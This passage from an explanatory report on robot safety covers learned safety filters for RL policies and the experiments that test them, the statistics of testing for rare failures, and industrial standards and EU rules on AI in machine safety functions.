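These examples share several features, each of which makes one of the gaps smaller. The policies work from depth images, sometimes reduced to a few distances, so the colour of a wall doesn't affect them. The robots have rigid bodies with known weights, which simulators handle well. Most obstacles are stationary and have simple shapes, so training is more likely to cover what the robot will meet. The limits concern collisions, joint angles or motor torque, which a simulator can calculate from geometry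 and forces.

Many jobs lack these features. A care robot that carries drinks must deal with liquids, soft materials and people who react to it, and some of the harms it could cause are hard even to define in a simulator. A drone's success in flying among trees is therefore weak evidence of how such a robot would behave, even if both use the same training algorithm.

Published tests also make it hard to tell how much safety a policy loses when it moves from simulation to a real machine, because many report only success rates, often from a few runs. Even those rates can change in ways the simulator doesn't predict, as they did for *MonoRace*.

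Ten real runs are too few to show whether a robot collides as rarely in reality as in simulation. If it collides in 5.7% of runs in both, it has a 56% chance of completing ten real runs without a collision. If its real collision rate is 20%, that chance is still 11%.

A better test would run the same policy in simulation and on the real machine, and count violations by the same definition. On the real machine, an independent system such as motion-capture cameras would need to count them, so that errors in the robot's own sensors don't affect the result. If the violation rate is 5% in simulation and 10% on the real machine, testers would need about 150 real runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

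## When must a separate safety system stand behind the learned policy?

A learned policy needs a separate safety system when its mistakes could seriously injure someone and its developers can't show that those mistakes are rare enough. Most robots that work near people need one, because it can take millions of hours of testing to show that such mistakes are rare enough. This system may be a safety filter, which replaces dangerous commands, or a simpler device that stops the machine. Neither helps much if the same misleading image causes both it and the policy to fail.

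### How a filter decides

A safety filter goes through the same steps at every decision:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as driving on at 1.5 metres per second.
2. The filter predicts what the action would lead to, using a model of the machine and its surroundings.
3. It checks whether the machine could still avoid a failure afterwards.
4. If so, the machine carries out the proposed action. If not, the filter substitutes the closest safe action or one from a backup policy.

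The third step has to cover more than the next moment. Suppose the warehouse cart is travelling at 1.5 metres per second in an aisle too narrow to steer in, and needs at least 1.125 metres to stop. If a rack stands 1 metre ahead, the cart hasn't touched anything yet, but it will hit the rack at 0.5 metres per second even if it brakes as hard as it can.

Reachability analysis finds all such states, from which the machine can no longer avoid failure. It uses this rule:

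V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

- ℓ(s) is a safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the rack. It is negative if the machine has already failed.
- s′ is the state that action a leads to.
- V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will have from now on if it always takes the safest action.

When V is negative, failure is certain. In the example, V is −0.125 metres, because the rack would have to be 12.5 centimetres further away for the cart to stop in time. *Agile But Safe* estimates danger by a similar rule but assumes that the fast policy stays in control.

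Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, distinguish three main kinds of filter:

| Kind | What it works out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | How fast the machine may approach the edge of a known safe set | Someone has to find the safe set first |
| Reachability | The largest set of states from which the machine can stay safe | An exact solution is practical only up to about six state variables |
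| Predictive filter | Whether a safe continuation exists, by simulating ahead from the proposed action | It needs a good model and enough time to run it |

For machines with more than six state variables, researchers often use RL to train a neural network that approximates V. This makes the calculation practical but loses the guarantee of an exact solution.

### A filter on a real humanoid

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, placed a barrier filter between an RL policy and the motors of two real robots. For the speed of a joint, the filter enforces

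acceleration ≤ λ × (speed limit − speed)

where λ is a positive constant. With λ at 10 per second and a limit of 2 radians per second, a joint turning at 1.8 may speed up by at most 2 radians per second squared. At 2.1, it must slow down by at least 1. Similar conditions cover joint positions and the distances between the robot's own parts, and a cap covers torque. At each control step, a solver looks for the movement that stays closest to the policy's command while meeting every condition.

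One of the robots was a Unitree H1 humanoid. Its walking policy had already trained under limits on joint position, torque and ankle collisions, using the method from *CaT*. The researchers tried two versions of the filter, one that stays close to the policy's torques and one that stays close to the accelerations those torques would produce. These are violations per second on the real robot:

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter matching torque | Filter matching acceleration |
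|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version of the filter reduced violations by 92%, almost entirely by enforcing the torque limit. It reduced joint-speed violations much less, and the other version increased them. The policy had not trained under a speed limit, so the filter alone had to enforce it.

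In simulation, both versions prevented every violation. The real robot was harder to control because the filter relied on an inaccurate model. The robot's mass differed from the manufacturer's description by more than 8 kilograms, a discrepancy the researchers could only partly correct. The filter also estimates outside forces with a slight delay, which probably mattered each time a foot hit the ground.

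The other robot was a Kinova arm, and its policy had been trained without safety limits. When the researchers started the arm from an unfamiliar position, the policy alone exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the arm violated no limits. In ordinary movements, the filter changed the arm's path by less than half a millimetre.

The H1 policy used no camera, only motion and joint readings, its own previous actions, the timing of its steps and a commanded speed. The paper doesn't mention a camera for the Kinova policy, and none of the limits concerned people or objects around the robot. The experiment therefore supports using a filter to keep a robot from damaging itself, but provides little evidence about vision-based safety.

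A filter for joint limits protects a humanoid's motors, but it doesn't keep the robot upright, so it doesn't make a person standing nearby any safer. In 200 simulated trials of fast walking, the policy alone lasted a median of 2.6 seconds before violating a joint or self-collision limit. With the filter, the robot fell after about 3 seconds in every trial.

On uneven simulated ground, the solver sometimes found no movement that met all the conditions. The filter then either damped the joints or passed on the policy's command with capped torque. Both fallbacks gave up the formal guarantee when the robot was in the most difficulty.

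### Filters for harms that only images show

An engineer can write a formula for joint speed but not easily for a spill. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore trained a filter to learn what spilling looks like. They tested it on a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

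The researchers recorded 1,300 attempts with two cameras. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled sweets. People labelled the images that showed a spill. A world model learned to predict how each action would change the latent state, so the researchers didn't need a formula for how a soft bag bends or how sweets roll. A classifier learned to recognise spills in that state. The researchers then used RL inside the world model to estimate V and train a backup policy.

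The main benefit of reachability is early warning. In a related simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The estimate of V became negative at step 14, when the blocks had only begun to tip, while the classifier didn't detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

On the real arm, the researchers tested the filter with a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing most of the bag, and in 4 of 15 runs with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. A second policy, which already lifted the bag safely, worked as well with the filter as without it.

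The policies that lifted the bag learned by imitation, but the backup policy learned by RL from images. The backup policy also has an explicit definition of failure and ran on a real arm, so it meets all four tests for a full case, at the laboratory stage. Nakamura and colleagues say the system has no formal assurance because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can each be wrong.

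*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a vision network trained on large image collections improves such filters. It compares five of these networks in simulation, both unchanged and with further training for the filter. The most consistent was a version of DINOv2 that summarises the whole picture in one short list of numbers. The table gives its results after further training, where violations are the average number of unsafe states per run.

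| Simulated task | No filter: violations | No filter: success | Filter: violations | Filter: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl | 5.0 | 36% | 0.4 | 44% |
| Car avoids two obstacles, filmed from above | 8.2 | 98% | 0.6 | 98% |
| Car with an on-board camera drives among hazards | 61.1 | 100% | 30.7 | 26% |

The third task, which is the most like driving a warehouse cart, had the worst result. The filter halved the violations, but the car reached its goal in only about a quarter of runs.

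Some filters were worse than using no filter. In the apple task, a filter built on a different network raised violations from 5.0 to 8.1. A network that was good at recognising failures in a picture didn't necessarily make a good filter, because a filter has to predict failures before they happen. A developer therefore needs to test the complete filter on the robot's actual task.

### When one image misleads both

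The filter for Skittles still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two of three M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the vision network recognised the new bags as similar to the old ones, but that the world model couldn't predict how the new bags would move.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a world model's prediction error can hide a danger. The model had never been trained on a car entering a certain forbidden area, and it predicted that a car there would jump instantly to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would approve the action.

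Several networks each predict the next latent state. If their predictions disagree by more than a set threshold, the safety filter treats the action as a failure and steers the robot back towards familiar situations. In effect, the robot must avoid whatever the networks can't predict, even if it is harmless.

But several networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* demonstrates this with a simulated car that enters a slippery area and travels 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicts. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car crashed. The paper's own filter compares each prediction with the next image. When the two differ, it takes a range of latent states around the prediction and chooses an action as if the car were in the least safe one. In the example, this made the car turn away in time.

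Comparing predictions with images only helps if the images show the problem. If the encoder fails to represent a glass door, the door is missing from both the prediction and the latent state that follows, so the two match and nothing triggers the filter.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states that a safety filter can distinguish only what its encoder keeps. If the encoder discards whether a cup has a lid, the filter must either slow the robot for every cup or risk spilling the open ones. Designers can add safety prediction to the encoder's training, as SafeDreamer does, or give the filter a separate encoder trained on safety labels. A separate encoder can keep information that the policy's encoder discards, but it can't help when glare hides a person from the only camera, so the safety system also needs a different kind of sensor for such cases.

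### Does a filter make the robot worse at its job?

The car that reached its goal in 26% of runs is a good example of why many researchers expect safety filters to reduce performance. Oh and colleagues prove that this loss isn't inevitable. Under their assumptions, a policy that trains and runs with a filter can do as well as the best policy that never causes a failure. The assumptions are demanding:

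- A perfect filter exists. It replaces an action only if the action would take the machine out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever.
- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The machine, its surroundings, the reward and the filter all follow rules that don't change over time.
- The reward for a single step can't be infinitely large or small.

The RL algorithm must also be one that would eventually find the best policy without a filter.

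In the proof, a perfect filter lets every safe action through unchanged, so the best safe behaviour is still available to the policy. The filter replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, so the policy gains nothing by proposing them. Ordinary RL can then pursue the reward without a separate penalty for danger.

In two simulated driving tasks, a predictive filter prevented every violation during training. The policies trained with it earned at least as much reward as those trained without it. Stopping was always safe for the car, an advantage that a drone or a walking humanoid lacks. The filter could also simulate an action's consequences in the same simulator that ran the task.

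An imperfect filter can still reduce performance. If the cart can safely take a blind corner at 1.2 metres per second but its filter allows only 0.6, the corner takes twice as long, however the policy is trained. If the filter is added only after training, the policy may also keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. The car in the study by Tabbara and colleagues had both problems, because its filter was a learned approximation and its policy had learned to reach the goal with no penalty for hitting hazards.

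A filter can improve performance if unsafe actions also spoil the task. In a simulated block-lifting task, the filter by Nakamura and colleagues raised the rate of successful lifts without a toppled block from 64% to 80%. Another filter, based on the estimated risk of a violation, left 70% of attempts unfinished at its stricter setting, and blocks still fell in 22%. How much a filter reduces performance therefore depends heavily on how precisely it separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

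### Why testing the policy alone takes so long

Suppose a learned policy has to keep a machine from endangering people without any separate system, and the developers want to show that it fails dangerously less than once per million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the number of failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence is

hours = −ln(0.05) / rate ≈ 3 / rate

| Allowed dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots |
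|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 300 hours |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 3,000 hours |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 30,000 hours |

To demonstrate a failure rate of no more than one per million hours, 1,000 robots would each have to run for 3,000 hours, or 125 days nonstop, without a failure. A single failure would raise the total requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. If the developers then retrained the policy, they would have no simple way to count the earlier hours toward the new version.

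Even three million hours could be misleading, because the calculation applies only to the conditions in which the robots ran. A thousand robots in similar warehouses may all, by luck, avoid the same rare situation, such as a child on the floor.

A separate safety system greatly reduces the testing needed to demonstrate safety, because the policy and the safety system can be tested separately. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous command less than once per 100 hours, and an independent emergency stop misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those commands. A dangerous command then gets through less than once per million hours. Showing each of those two figures with 95% confidence would take about 300 hours without a dangerous command and 30,000 staged emergencies without a missed stop. At one emergency per minute, the second test would take 500 hours.

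The saving disappears if the same images mislead both systems. If 1 in 100 of the policy's dangerous commands comes from an image that also misleads the stop, a dangerous command can get through about once per 10,000 hours instead of once per million. Staged emergencies would reveal the problem only if they included such images.

### What standards and law require

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level. Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to do its job:

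| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

The target of less than one failure per million hours is therefore the upper limit on the failure rate for level d. Manufacturers of conventional safety equipment show that they meet it by calculating the rate from the known failure rates of the parts, rather than by running the equipment for three million hours. They also add duplicate channels and self-checks so that a single fault doesn't disable the equipment. The standard also has requirements for design and software.

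Data on worn-out parts can't predict how often a vision network will mistake a person for a shadow. The network can make that mistake even when it runs on certified hardware and no part has broken.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse carts. It calls for a system that detects people in the truck's path, generally at performance level d. Manufacturers often use a safety-rated laser scanner that stops the truck if anything enters a set zone. The learned policy can steer the truck between stops, but it can't override the scanner.

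ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete installation around it. The 2025 edition states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly than the previous one and adds guidance, previously published separately, on robots that share a workspace with people. On an RL-trained arm, the safety controls rather than the policy would normally enforce the limits on speed, force and position.

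A certified robot can still be dangerous at some sites. According to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, the American standard R15.08 now requires organisations to assess each site for risks such as potholes, low obstructions and narrow passages before they install warehouse robots.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from 20 January 2027, an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The same applies to such systems inside a complete machine. The manufacturer must also define limits that later learning can't exceed.

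The regulation makes the division between policy and safety system legally important. A learned policy that steers a cart doesn't put the cart in this category if a conventional scanner stops it, but a learned camera system that decides when the cart must stop may well do so. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the machine is sold, so a manufacturer would need advice on this.

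National Law Review's *Implementing AI as a Safety Program Ally in Manufacturing Settings* explains that OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency, has no specific regulations for AI in safety programmes. Employers keep their existing legal duty to protect workers and can't pass it to a supplier or an algorithm.

### Should AI ever carry the safety function?

EHS Today accepts AI for navigation and routing but argues that a robot must stop according to fixed rules that engineers can verify. An AI system may behave unpredictably in unusual situations, and nobody may be able to explain its decision afterwards. EHS Today considers that risk unacceptable when a 3,000-pound vehicle is among workers.

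By contrast, NVIDIA argues that traditional safety methods suit structured spaces but are inadequate for robots that work outside cages, among people, so AI has to be part of the safety system. NVIDIA sells a platform for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using the platform in its system for detecting people.

EHS Today's argument is better supported wherever a simple stop works. A laser scanner can trigger a stop without recognising that an object is a person, and engineers can calculate how often the scanner will fail. None of the image-based filters described above has comparable evidence of reliability.

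NVIDIA's argument is stronger for harms that don't depend on distance. A fixed protective zone can't tell a closed bottle from an open one or a spoon from a knife. A scanner that measures in a single plane can also miss a shelf or a person's arm above that plane.

An accident reported in EHS Today shows the same weakness. In 2018, a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot was working as designed, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying. The article concludes that a site assessment should have found the gap. A camera that recognised the can might also have helped, if its developers had thought to include such cans in the training data.

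The two positions are compatible if vision can only make the robot more cautious. Automation World's *Why Industrial Operators Need Open Platform Ecosystems For AI-Driven Robotics* describes a typical arrangement in which AI interprets the task, a controller manages the motion, and a safety system governs when and how the robot may move. A camera-based filter could sit above that safety system. It might slow the cart for a worker kneeling five metres ahead, while the scanner would still stop the cart for anything close. If the camera missed the worker, the cart would have the same protection as it had without the filter, and a false alarm would only delay it.

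This reasoning fails if engineers shrink the scanner's zone because the camera seems reliable. The camera then performs part of the safety function, so they need evidence that it is reliable enough for that role.

Some jobs, such as a care robot handing someone a cup, would be impossible if a fixed safety zone kept the robot away from people. A separate system can still limit the robot's speed and force, but it can't detect whether the drink is scalding. Until a vision system has been shown to recognise such hazards reliably, the operator can restrict the job, for example by having the robot serve only cool drinks in plastic cups.
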